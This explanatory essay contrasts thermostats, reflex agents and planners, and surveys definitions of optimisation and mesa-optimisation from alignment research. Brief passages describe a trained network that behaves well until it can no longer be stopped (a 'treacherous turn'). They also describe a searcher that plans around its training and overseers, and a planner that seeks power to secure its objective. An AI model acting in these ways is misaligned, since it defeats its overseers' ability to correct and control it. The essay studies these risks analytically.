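# Reflex Agents, Feedback Controllers and Goal-Directed Optimisers: Do Learned Agents Steer the World Toward a Set Point?

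## Feedback controllers, reflex agents and planners

A feedback controller measures some quantity and acts to bring it closer to a fixed value, as a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees. A reflex agent maps what it senses straight to an action. A planner predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and picks the action whose outcome scores best on some objective. When a person has written the program, anyone who reads it can tell which kind it is. Trained neural networks are harder to classify, because training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the mechanism that results. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether a network that plays a game, or a language model that carries out office work, is closer to the thermostat or to the planner. The answer affects what to expect of it in situations unlike its training.

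### One heated room

A thermostat controls a room's temperature using a thermometer as its sensor and a heater as its actuator, the part that can change the temperature. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, which engineers call the set point. The thermostat subtracts the thermometer's reading from the set point to get the error. Cold weather, wind and open doors also change the temperature, and these are called disturbances. The thermostat turns the heat up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. This is called negative feedback because the action always opposes the error. Positive feedback would push the temperature further in the direction it was already moving.

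Most household thermostats control temperature crudely. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat that turns the furnace on when the room is slightly below the set point and off when it is slightly above, so the temperature cycles around the set point indefinitely. A smoother controller supplies heat in proportion to the error. Even an on-off furnace can do this if the controller varies how long it runs. For example, Haidekker (2014), in *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat*, uses a 30-minute cycle in which eight minutes of heating might be just enough to hold the temperature, depending on the weather.

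Proportional control is simple enough to solve exactly. Write T for the room temperature, T_out for the temperature outdoors and u for the heater's power. The room obeys

τ dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + G u

The first term on the right is heat leaking away, faster the warmer the room is compared with the outdoors. G is the number of degrees by which one unit of power eventually lifts the room above the outdoor temperature, and τ (tau) is a time that sets how sluggishly the room responds. The controller's whole rule is

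u = k (T* − T)

where T* is the set point and k, the gain, is how much power the controller calls for per degree of error. Put the rule into the room's equation, set dT/dt to zero because the room has settled, and solve for T:

T = (T_out + Gk T*) / (1 + Gk)

With a set point of 20 degrees, an outdoor temperature of 5 and Gk = 4, the room settles at 17 degrees. It settles below the set point because the heater runs only while there is an error, and it takes an error of 3 degrees to produce enough heat to raise the room by 12 degrees, from 5 to 17. If the outdoor temperature then falls to −5, the room settles at 15, so a disturbance of 10 degrees shifts it by 2. If the heater had stayed at its earlier power, the room would have dropped the full 10 degrees, to 7. Feedback divides the disturbance by 1 + Gk, which is 5 here, without using a weather report or a description of the walls.

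A higher gain shrinks the shortfall. The Pearson chapter applies the same algebra to a car's cruise control at 65 miles per hour. On a 1 percent slope, the car loses 5 mph with a fixed throttle, but only about a twentieth of 1 mph with a controller that has a loop gain of 100 (the counterpart of Gk). A higher gain can also make a system unstable. The room's equation is stable at any gain because the heat arrives at once, but real heaters and thermometers lag, and a strong response to an old reading overshoots. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example with three lags in a row, in which gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50, 33 and 17 percent, and the system becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

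Integral action removes the remaining error without any such increase in proportional gain. The controller adds up the error over time and supplies extra heat in proportion to the running total:

u = k (T* − T) + k_i ∫ (T* − T) dt

While the room is below 20, the total grows and so does the heat. The heater's power can level off only when the error is zero, and at that point the stored total alone sets the heater to the power needed, enough to keep the room 15 degrees warmer than outdoors when it is 5 outside and 25 degrees warmer when it is −5. Åström and Murray point out that this proof assumes only that a resting state exists, so the room need not obey a linear equation and the controller need not contain any of the room's constants.

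The room may not be able to settle at 20 degrees, though. Suppose the heater can keep the room at most 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is −5 outdoors, the heater runs at full power, the room stays at 15, and the accumulated error keeps growing without changing anything. If an open window is causing the problem, it stays open, because the controller can only adjust the heater.

### What goes on inside the agent

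The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the usual classification of agents by their inner workings. It has four types, and the room can illustrate each of them.

A simple reflex agent acts on its current reading alone, by rules of the form "if this, then that". The proportional controller is one: the same reading always produces the same heat, whatever happened an hour ago. Hahsler, in *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides that follows the textbook, gives the old wall thermostat as an example, a metal spring that bends with temperature and opens or closes a contact. (Strictly, a thermostat with a gap between its on and off points does carry one piece of memory, namely whether the furnace is already running.)

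A model-based reflex agent also stores an estimate of things it cannot currently sense, and updates that estimate using some knowledge of how the world changes. Suppose a thermostat has no window sensor. If the temperature drops two degrees in five minutes with the heater on, the program records "window open", and a rule keeps the heater off while that entry stands. The agent uses its model to estimate the present state of the world, but a fixed rule still picks the action. The integral controller is hard to classify this way. Its memory is a running total, which few people would call a model of the room, although some theorems tie good regulation to having a model of the thing regulated.

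A goal-based agent predicts the outcomes of its possible actions and chooses an action that achieves its goal. If the goal is 20 degrees by seven in the morning, it predicts the temperature at seven for a heater that starts at four, at five and at six, and chooses a starting time that succeeds. A utility-based agent scores the outcomes, so it can trade one good against another and allow for chance. Suppose each unit of fuel counts as a loss of 1 and a cold room as a loss of 10. Starting at four uses 3 units and always works, while starting at six uses 1 unit but leaves the room cold on a frosty night. If the chance of frost is 30 percent, the late start has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the agent starts at four. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is 2, so the agent waits until six. The word "planner" covers both kinds of agent, provided they compare alternatives by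 their predicted outcomes.

A controller can predict without planning. Many industrial controllers add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray show that this amounts to acting on the error expected a short time ahead, estimated by extending a straight line through the recent readings. A formula then turns the predicted error into one action, and the controller never compares that action with alternatives.

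An adjustable target does not distinguish planners from reflex agents either. Russell and Norvig argue that planners are more flexible because a new destination is enough to redirect them, whereas a reflex taxi's rules for when to turn work for only one destination and must all be replaced for another. This is true of the taxi but less true of the thermostat, whose rule contains the set point as a number that anyone can change by turning the dial. Turning the dial cannot, however, add a new means, such as closing the window, or a new quantity to control, such as humidity. Some reflex devices have no target to adjust. The University of Oxford's *Goal-based agents* observes that a simple cleaning robot ends up cleaning the room because its designers arranged its movements to have that effect, and its program contains no target.

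"Reflex agent" and "feedback controller" thus answer different questions. "Reflex agent" describes the inside of a system: observation in, action out, no comparison of consequences. "Feedback controller" describes a loop that runs out through the world and back, in which the action changes the quantity and the changed quantity alters the next action. A thermostat is both. An eye-blink is only a reflex. Something approaches, the lid closes, and no measured error guides the lid on its way down. The narrowing of the pupil in bright light, by contrast, is a reflex with a loop, since a smaller pupil lets in less of the light that set it off. (Textbooks sometimes use the bare word "controller" for any agent whatever, so the word "feedback" is doing work.)

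Planners can also work with or without a feedback loop. A program that computes tonight's heating schedule from the forecast and then runs it without checking the thermometer is a planner with no feedback. Model predictive control, a standard method in industry, adds feedback. It plans some hours ahead with a model of the building, carries out the beginning of the plan, measures again and replans. Large systems often combine these types in layers. In the delivery robot of *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, the top layer works through a list of places to visit, which a planner could supply, and passes down one target position at a time. The layer below steers toward that position and turns left whenever a whisker touches something. One can ask whether each layer is a reflex agent or a planner, but the question has no good answer for the robot as a whole.

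Different internal mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. In principle, a table listing an action for every possible history of observations would reproduce any planner's choices without planning. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a compact program that plays well must use a more sophisticated method than looking up moves. The size of the table does not establish how much more sophisticated that method is, or whether it has to be planning.

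### Rules that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to produce a policy, a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions or probabilities of actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more total reward over time. For the room, a designer might set the reward to minus the distance from 20 degrees, with a further penalty for fuel use, and train the policy over many simulated winters. Because later rewards count too, the policy may learn to heat the room before a cold evening arrives. It may do this by predicting the cold, or it may follow a plain reflex such as "at four o'clock in January, heat". Training can favour that reflex because of its effect on the room at eight o'clock, even if the policy makes no prediction about eight o'clock when it runs.

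Model-free methods learn from the agent's experience alone. Model-based methods also use a model that predicts how the environment will respond. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a paper on heating and ventilation, notes that model-free agents need years or decades of data to control a building, while model predictive control needs an accurate model of the building, which takes expert labour or suitable historical records to produce. Dyna-style learning is a compromise that alternates between fitting a building model and training the agent, which does much of its practice on the model instead of the real building.

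These labels are easy to misread, because in reinforcement learning they describe the training method. A policy from Dyna-style training counts as model-based even if it runs afterwards as a pure reflex, with the building model left behind. And a network from model-free training might contain something that works as a world model, and perhaps a search over actions too, since nothing in the method rules that out. Knowing how an agent learned leaves open what it learned to be. (In Russell and Norvig's "model-based reflex agent" the same word does describe the agent's inside.)

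### Purpose as feedback

The idea that purpose might be a matter of feedback predates the field of artificial intelligence. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea in a short philosophical essay that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and animals.

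Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition. They reserve "teleological", an old word for explanation by ends, for behaviour guided by negative feedback. This excludes a snake's strike at a frog, which is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. They also describe how feedback can fail when a machine following a moving light overshoots, swings back too far, and then swings further still. They saw the same growing oscillation in patients with damage to the cerebellum who try to lift a glass of water to the mouth.

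"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. But the scheme does not distinguish a cat that extrapolates the mouse's path from one that considers two routes and takes the better one, because the paper studies outputs in relation to inputs and leaves internal organisation aside. By its definitions, a thermostat has a purpose as fully as a planner does. The symbolic AI of the 1950s instead modelled thought as reasoning inside the head. The disagreement continues today over whether "optimiser" should mean a system that searches among options or one that steers the world.

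Three questions remain about agents produced by training. The first is whether training produces a bundle of reflexes, a feedback controller with some set point, a planner, or layers of each. The second is how the objective carries over when circumstances change. A thermostat moved to a greenhouse will hold the air around its sensor at 20 degrees, whatever the plants need, while a planner might adapt its methods skilfully to the greenhouse and still pursue the wrong end. The third is whether power-seeking follows, meaning the pursuit of resources, options or continued operation because they help with many further ends. A thermostat takes no precautions against a power cut, but a planner with the same objective of 20 degrees might buy a generator, if buying one is among the actions it can consider and its predictions run far enough ahead to include the cut.

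## Two meanings of optimising: searching among options and steering the world

A program that compares a thousand heating schedules can bring a bedroom to 20 degrees, and so can a thermostat, without comparing any options. Researchers call both optimisers, the program because it searches among options and the thermostat because it steers the temperature toward a set point. Whether training tends to produce optimisers depends a good deal on which sense is meant.

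### Optimisation in bits

One early attempt to make the word precise ignored mechanism and looked only at results. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking all the possible outcomes from worst to best. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that actually came about, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The smaller this share, the harder the result would have been to hit by accident. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm of the share:

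optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

Optimisation is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. An outcome that only 1 in 1,024 can match counts as 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome counts as 19.9.

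If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure has to use a probability instead of a count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one under a "default" distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The number of bits then measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimiser.

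All this suits a search very well. Suppose a program holds 1,024 heating schedules in memory, scores each for comfort and fuel, and returns the best. The list of options and the scoring rule are both there to read. A schedule drawn at random would do as well once in 1,024 times, so the program has achieved 10 bits. (Even here the programmer has some say. Padding the list with another 1,024 useless schedules would raise the figure to 11 bits for the same answer.)

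The thermostat is much harder to score because its score depends on what we compare it with. Suppose it is 5 degrees outdoors and the heater can warm the room by up to 20 degrees, so the room can settle anywhere from 5 to 25. The thermostat keeps it between 19 and 21. A heater stuck at a random power would do as well one time in ten, so compared with that the thermostat scores 3.3 bits. Compared with a heater that switches to a new random power every hour for twelve hours, it scores about 40 bits if outcomes are ranked by their worst hour. Compared with a heater that is off, its score is infinite, because the room would certainly have been at 5 degrees. Compared with a heater already set to the right power in steady weather, it scores zero.

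The thermostat contains none of these alternatives. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), made this point in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A controller takes one path through the world, so the "space of possibilities" in the formula consists of things that never happened, which an observer has to supply. The observer may have to supply the objective too, since a controller need not contain one. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* goes further, arguing that choosing the default distribution is basically the entire problem. To call a taco in the desert less likely than a taco in Berkeley, one must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is what the measure was supposed to reveal.

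Measuring optimisation in bits has other problems. Bits record the order of outcomes but not the gaps between them, so a second-best outcome can get the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or much worse. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by scoring every outcome relative to the worst one, but finds that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low. Bits also don't measure effort, so someone who presses a button that happens to produce their favourite possible world gets a very high score.

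Yudkowsky's more recent account puts less weight on the number. *Optimization* (2026), a wiki entry he edited on the online forum LessWrong, treats optimisation as a viewpoint that is useful when the end of a process is easier to predict than its steps. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, though almost nobody can predict its next move. For a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, the steps are easier to predict. Following the slope from point to point shows which pit the ball will get stuck in, while assuming that it is "trying" to reach the bottom gives the wrong answer. A thermostat falls somewhere in between, because one can predict tonight's temperature without knowing who will open which door, but the thermostat's individual moves are also easy to predict.

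### A definition by what happens inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) took the opposite approach and defined optimisers by mechanism. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A training algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Most of the networks it produces are not optimisers in this sense. An image classifier, for instance, generally does no internal search.

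Sometimes, though, training might produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta", because it sits one level below the training algorithm. The training algorithm, called the base optimiser, scores networks by a base objective that programmers write. The network scores its options by a mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good scores, rather than one that anyone wrote. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

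Their example of a non-optimiser is a bottle cap. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the optimising. It would be hard to exclude using a test based on results alone, because any object, even a brick, perfectly maximises an objective that awards 1 when the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour. They grant that a bottle cap arguably has one, but knowing it doesn't help anyone predict anything.

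They also looked inside the network because they expected its mechanism to matter for safety. Once training ends, the base objective no longer influences what the network does. If the network searches, it computes its actions from the mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing the mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, even where the two objectives differ. But this argument assumes that searching gives a system a coherent objective, and they concede in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

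One of those authors soon questioned the "sufficient" half. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, separates a system that runs an optimisation algorithm from a system that optimises its surroundings, and sees no reason why the first should imply the second. If the scheduling program finds the best of 1,024 schedules and prints it but has no connection to the heater, it has searched thoroughly without warming the room. Skalse suggests keeping a separate word, "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", for systems that do optimise their surroundings.

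### From a bottle cap to a chess program

Demski objected to the "necessary" half. He wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in reply to Hubinger and colleagues, and he thought their definition left out too much. By "selection" he means search, in which an algorithm tries candidates, scores each one and returns a single result. It can try any candidate at any time, and bad candidates along the way do no harm. His standard example of "control" is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering but only one flight. Each adjustment affects both how well the flight goes and what the missile can still do afterwards. Control in this sense is broader than feedback control in engineering, since it includes anything that has only one attempt at acting in the world and must do well on it.

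Demski then lines up five systems, from the most inert to the most agent-like.

| System | Senses and corrects | Represents its target | Searches among options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually, as a number | No |
| Plant | Yes, in many ways at once | Not apparently | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple world model | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes, move by move | Yes, in how it scores moves | Yes |

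The definition from Hubinger and colleagues requires a yes in both of the last two columns, so only the chess program meets it. Demski's notion of control includes the thermostat and everything below it in the table. Nobody disputes that the bottle cap is not an optimiser, and few people would object to excluding the thermostat, which has an explicit target but only one way to reach it.

The two sides disagree about plants. Hubinger and colleagues mention them as organisms that are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Demski sees a plant as a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, but no single part stores the target, because the link between sensing and responding is spread across many sensors and many responses. If a trained network worked this way, an inspector would find no stored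 objective, yet the network might still steer the world strongly in some direction.

The missile is also hard to classify because it may calculate its course by formula from a simple model of where its target is. (Demski is unsure how real missiles work.) Such a missile represents an objective and reasons about how to reach it, but it fails the 2019 test because it doesn't compare alternatives. Engineers can often work out in advance which control rule gives the best expected performance and build only that rule, so the finished device does what a search would have recommended without searching.

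A chess program fits both definitions. It plays each game once, so it is a controller, and it chooses moves by examining many possibilities, so it also selects. Demski remarks that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. He thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before this point, but he does not insist that there is one correct place to draw the line.

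He cares about the distinction because it affects which failures people watch for. A network without any search could still optimise powerfully for the wrong thing and do severe damage, but it probably would not plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until nobody can stop it and then changes course. A safety programme that looked only for mesa-optimisers would be watching for treacherous turns and could miss the damage done by a network that doesn't search.

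The bits measure does not settle these cases. Very few arrangements of matter hold water in a bottle, so a bottle cap is a highly optimised object, but its designer did the optimising. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue made a one-time effort, while the machine had to optimise each game separately. A bottle cap does nothing comparable when someone puts it on a new bottle. Demski suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power" that scores bottle caps very low and elaborate feedback loops high, whether or not they use search, but he does not supply one.

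### Attempts to sharpen the line

Demski calls his distinction a pair of clusters and tries several ways to define it. One uses the quality of feedback. An ordinary search can measure exactly how good any option is, whereas a controller gets the full result only when it is too late. This definition has some merit, because if each evaluation required infinite resources, a search would have to select one option without testing it, as a controller does. But many searches get poor feedback. The usual method for training neural networks estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of the data. A chess program cannot calculate the true value of a move, so it relies on rough estimates of later positions in its search tree. And a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

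Another possible test is whether choices affect later choices. Trying one heating schedule in a simulation doesn't affect the other 1,023, whereas moving a bishop affects every later move in the game. The multi-armed bandit problem is a counterexample. A gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts, and pulling one lever doesn't change the others. By this test the gambler is doing selection, but Demski regards it as control because each pull wins or loses real money. The gambler has to weigh learning more about an uncertain machine against playing the one that has paid best so far.

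That suggests asking whether only the final result matters or every result along the way does. Computer scientists call these offline and online problems. An engineer can let a network perform terribly for a million steps of training, provided it ends up good. But nobody would train a network from scratch on a live website, where it has to serve customers acceptably from the first minute. Demski considers this the best definition so far, and it explains a confusion about reinforcement learning, which grew out of online problems but is now mostly used as an offline method for producing agents. Evolution is a counterexample, however. Natural selection is a clear case of selection, yet it has no offline phase in which failures have no consequences, because every organism actually lives or dies.

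The last proposal is that selection describes the inside of a system and control the outside. A program that selects has options, tries them and scores them, while calling something a controller means only that it is effective, however it works inside. But people can look at either kind from either side. Engineers who ask how a trained network will do on data it has never seen are treating a search from the outside, as something that had one shot at getting the answer right. A decision theorist who looks for beliefs and goals in a controller, which may have neither, is treating it from the inside. On this view the two words name ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and a chess program can usefully be analysed in both ways. Demski ends by admitting to still being somewhat confused. When someone asked in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*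 (2026) whether there was an accepted threshold, the reply was that pinning it down was still an open research question.

### Searching the map and searching the territory

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thinks the useful distinction is between internal and external optimisation, and that the term "control" can be dropped. Internal optimisation is search. For external optimisation, Shimi borrows Alex Flint's idea of a physical system that moves to a small set of target states from many starting points. This version has the advantage that each kind has a fairly clear test. Researchers can test for internal optimisation by examining how the system works inside, and for external optimisation by disturbing the system and watching where it goes.

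He also suggested that every internal search is a case of external optimisation. This is doubtful, for much the reason Skalse gave. A heating program whose model of the house is badly wrong may search through schedules, choose the one that looks best and still leave the room freezing. Shimi's answer is that the search still drives the state of the computer running it to a target. That keeps the claim true but makes it much less interesting, because the people in the room care about the room. The word "search" is also a problem, because a program can find the lowest point of a simple bowl-shaped curve by setting the slope to zero and solving. Such a program seems to optimise, but it tries no candidates, so it seems odd to say that it searches.

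John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes searching in the world itself, the territory, from searching in a map of it. Suppose the task is to find the heaviest rock in a pile that does not outweigh a reference weight. One can search in the territory by using a balance scale, discarding each rock that is heavier than the reference and otherwise keeping it if it is heavier than the best rock so far. Or one can search in a map by first weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, and running the same procedure on the numbers. Wentworth places thermostats and heat-seeking missiles in the first category, and route-finding software and people making plans in the second.

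The division differs from Demski's in how it treats evolution, which selects but works directly on living things. It also offers an explanation of why the bits measure fails for thermostats. According to Wentworth, alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. A program that searches a map contains its own list of alternatives, but a thermostat has no such list, so the observer has to invent one. Even for evolution, biologists only imagine the "space of all DNA sequences", since only a tiny part of it has ever existed.

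Building a map takes effort, but it can save work when the task changes. With 1,000 rocks and only a balance, the direct method takes up to about 2,000 weighings for each new reference weight. Sorting the rocks first takes roughly 10,000 weighings, but each new reference then needs only about 10, so sorting takes fewer weighings overall from around the sixth task. Someone can also build a map before knowing what the task will be. However, every map adds possible sources of error. The scale may drift, a number may get garbled, or a label may end up on the wrong rock. A search in the territory doesn't depend on scales, recorded numbers or labels, just as a thermostat doesn't depend on a description of the walls.

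The distinction between searching in the territory and searching in a map matters in practice because an agent with a good map can take on a new objective without starting again from trial and error. Some readers of *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* reasonably doubted that the distinction is sharp. They objected that a spreadsheet is physical too, so the two methods may differ only in where they store information. A missile that flies by satellite navigation until it is close and then switches to its own sensors uses both methods. They also objected that a map helps only with questions its maker anticipated, since a list of rocks' weights is useless for finding the most beautiful rock.

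### Searches inside controllers

Strong controllers often contain searches, so it makes little sense to ask whether a capable system is a controller or a searcher. Demski points out that such a system can be scored separately in each role. It does well as a searcher if it picks the option that its world model rates highest, and as a controller if it gets results in the real world. The gap between the two scores is the error in its world model.

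A search can also contain a controller. A good search has to decide which candidate to examine next, and each examination uses computing time that it cannot recover, so the part that decides is a small controller. Some algorithms build a model of which regions look promising and could, when each evaluation takes enough time or resources, plan their next test by searching that model. Controllers themselves usually come from an outer search, since engineers and evolution both produce them by trying many and keeping what works.

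This outer search is easy to overlook. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, contrasts behaviour guided by predictions, such as a hacker looking for a way into a system, with behaviour shaped by selection, such as bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. Both can look equally purposeful. An observer who assumes the bacteria plan as the hacker does will expect them to cope with new obstacles better than they do. Someone who sees no thinking may make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much earlier searching went into the result. Douglas counts the training of neural networks as selection, which some readers disputed because training usually adjusts one network step by step rather than selecting from a population of competing networks.

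In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to what training might produce inside a network, and added a third type. A searcher runs an explicit search. It may be the most dangerous type, since with a good enough world model it could plan around its training and the people in charge of it. A controller steers by heuristics, as a plant does. A learner keeps improving at its task after its weights stop changing, by storing what it learns in its temporary activity, as some networks in reinforcement-learning experiments do.

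Training would favour learners because the training algorithm can adjust the weights only after the network has acted. If every round of a game has a new row of slot machines, the network must work out during the round which one pays, since adjusting the weights afterwards is too late to help in that round.

A bag of heuristics can respond only in ways that training has already put there, so it sounds fairly harmless outside familiar conditions. Demski thinks learning algorithms are less reassuring, because they can adapt to circumstances that training never contained and produce new and clever behaviour without running a search. He also warns that training methods that strongly favour fast computation might eliminate searchers by replacing each search with a stored table of its answers. Theorists using the 2019 definition could then claim to have solved mesa-optimisation while the other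 kinds remained.

However, improvement during use is weak evidence of a learning algorithm. A network that follows the rule "nine times in ten, pick the picture that has paid best over the last ten turns; otherwise pick one at random" will do better as a round goes on, but it is a reflex agent with a small memory. Any competent policy responds to what it observes. For example, a program that plays Pong responds to the ball's position, but it does not "learn" where the ball is in any interesting sense.

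Demski largely accepts this and treats the matter as one of degree. Imagine a network that predicts the weather in a place where rain always lasts exactly two days. After one wet day it forecasts another, using a fixed rule. If rainy spells vary in length and are more likely to continue the longer they last, the network's forecasts will become more confident over a wet week, which already looks a little like learning. If the pattern keeps changing, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in runs, the network needs something close to a general method for finding patterns. There is no obvious point at which it turns from a good model of the weather into a learner. The degree still matters for safety, because a network that only recognises which of its trained situations it is in will stay close to what training rewarded, while one that can work out a new situation for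 itself has more room to be competent at something nobody intended.

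## What a set point fixes: the sensor reading, the room or the wider world

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps something near 20, either the thermometer's reading or the temperature of the air. The distinction usually doesn't matter because the two agree, but they differ when somebody interferes, for instance by holding a candle under the sensor. An exact account of steering toward a set point therefore has to cover interference. Alex Flint's account of optimisation, from which Shimi took the idea of external optimisation, covers it.

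### Basins and targets

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states (the basin of attraction), despite disturbances (perturbations) along the way. The system is the whole physical arrangement, such as a room and its thermostat together, so Flint does not have to first pick out one part as the optimiser.

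His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)² by taking small steps downhill:

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x (x² − 2)

The program starts from a guess of 1, moves to 1.004, and settles at 1.41421 after more than a thousand steps. If someone pauses it halfway, overwrites x with 5 and resumes it, it still settles at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

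Flint takes the starting states to be all the numbers the computer can store, which is too broad. Overwriting x with −5 sends the program to −1.41421, whose square is also 2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stays there. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the numbers grow without limit. But Flint also holds that every basin of attraction has a boundary, and one finds it by trying cases like these.

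A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and a push only delays it. A barrier partway down can stop it permanently. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the arrangement withstand more kinds of interference, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But the robot also introduces new vulnerabilities. Changing one bit of its program may disable it, and flipping a sign may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

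Flint describes optimising systems by three measures. Robustness is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how far the part that optimises can be separated from what it optimises. The robot and the ball separate easily, but no part of a growing tree optimises the rest. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it equally good at reaching it. Changing a few memory cells can redirect the robot, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

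The heated room scores high on duality, with the thermostat and furnace on one side and the air on the other. It is also easy to retarget, by a small turn of the dial. Its robustness depends on which perturbations one has in mind. To make the claim exact, choose a quantity q, a set point q*, a tolerance ε, a list of perturbations and a time limit t. The system steers q toward q* if the following holds:

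after any perturbation on the list, q returns to within ε of q* by time t, and stays there until the next perturbation.

With a heater that can lift the room at most 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, the proportional thermostat with Gk = 4 keeps the room within 5 degrees of its set point of 20 at any steady outdoor temperature from −5 to 20. Integral action shrinks the tolerance almost to zero, but only at outdoor temperatures from 0 to 20, because the heater is too weak to reach the set point in colder weather. The time limit also matters because every furnace eventually breaks. Flint suggests adding such a limit to the definition or assuming an outside power supply.

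### Is it only an attractor?

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a surrounding region. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objected that the paper's definition adds nothing to this idea. The reviewer argued that even the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a basin is by definition a region from which the system reaches the target, so a push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot stop it from getting there. Flint himself says that his definition is very close to the idea of an attractor.

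Attractors are common, which makes it hard to separate optimisers from other systems. A room with its furnace off drifts to the outdoor temperature from any starting point, so it seems to be an optimising system with that temperature as its target. Flint answers that there is no sharp line, only a gradient of increasing robustness. The room's equation supports this. The thermostat reduces the effect of cold weather to a fifth, and it also returns the room to its resting temperature five times as fast after someone briefly warms the air with a hairdryer. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, takes much the same view, accepting attractors as optimisers but treating agents as the more interesting class.

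The reviewer's other, more serious complaint is that the definition leaves out the learning an agent needs to steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A theory of risk built on this definition would group bacteria and runaway global warming with dangerous AI, although each needs a different remedy. Still, coping with unknown worlds is also a matter of degree. An integral controller can hold rooms of quite different sizes at 20 degrees without any description of them, but it fails if the heater cools the room instead of warming it.

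### Four ways to disturb a room

Suppose a planner has the same target as the thermostat. It has a model of the house, and every few minutes it measures the temperature and replans. Its possible actions include running the heater, closing windows and making phone calls.

It is 5 degrees outdoors, and the proportional thermostat has been holding the room at 17. Someone opens a window, and the room now loses heat a third faster. If the heater stayed at its earlier power, the room would drop to 14. The thermostat adds heat as the temperature falls, so the room settles at 16.25. Integral action would bring it to the set point of 20, with the heater at exactly full power. The planner can also reach 20, with less heat, by closing the window.

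Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, compared three simple models of a person keeping a cursor on a target. One, which they called "cognitive", calculates the exact movements needed to produce a result and then carries them out. They concluded that creatures built this way could survive only in an implausibly stable world. This counts against planners that carry out a plan without checking the results, but not against planners that measure and replan.

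Now suppose the window is closed and a candle under the sensor makes it read 5 degrees too high while barely heating the room. An integral controller restores the reading to 20 by letting the room cool to 15. With the proportional thermostat, the reading and the room both start at 17, and end at 18 and 13. The candle's 5-degree error therefore raises the reading by only 1 degree and lowers the room temperature by 4. With a higher gain, the candle would change the reading less and the room temperature more.

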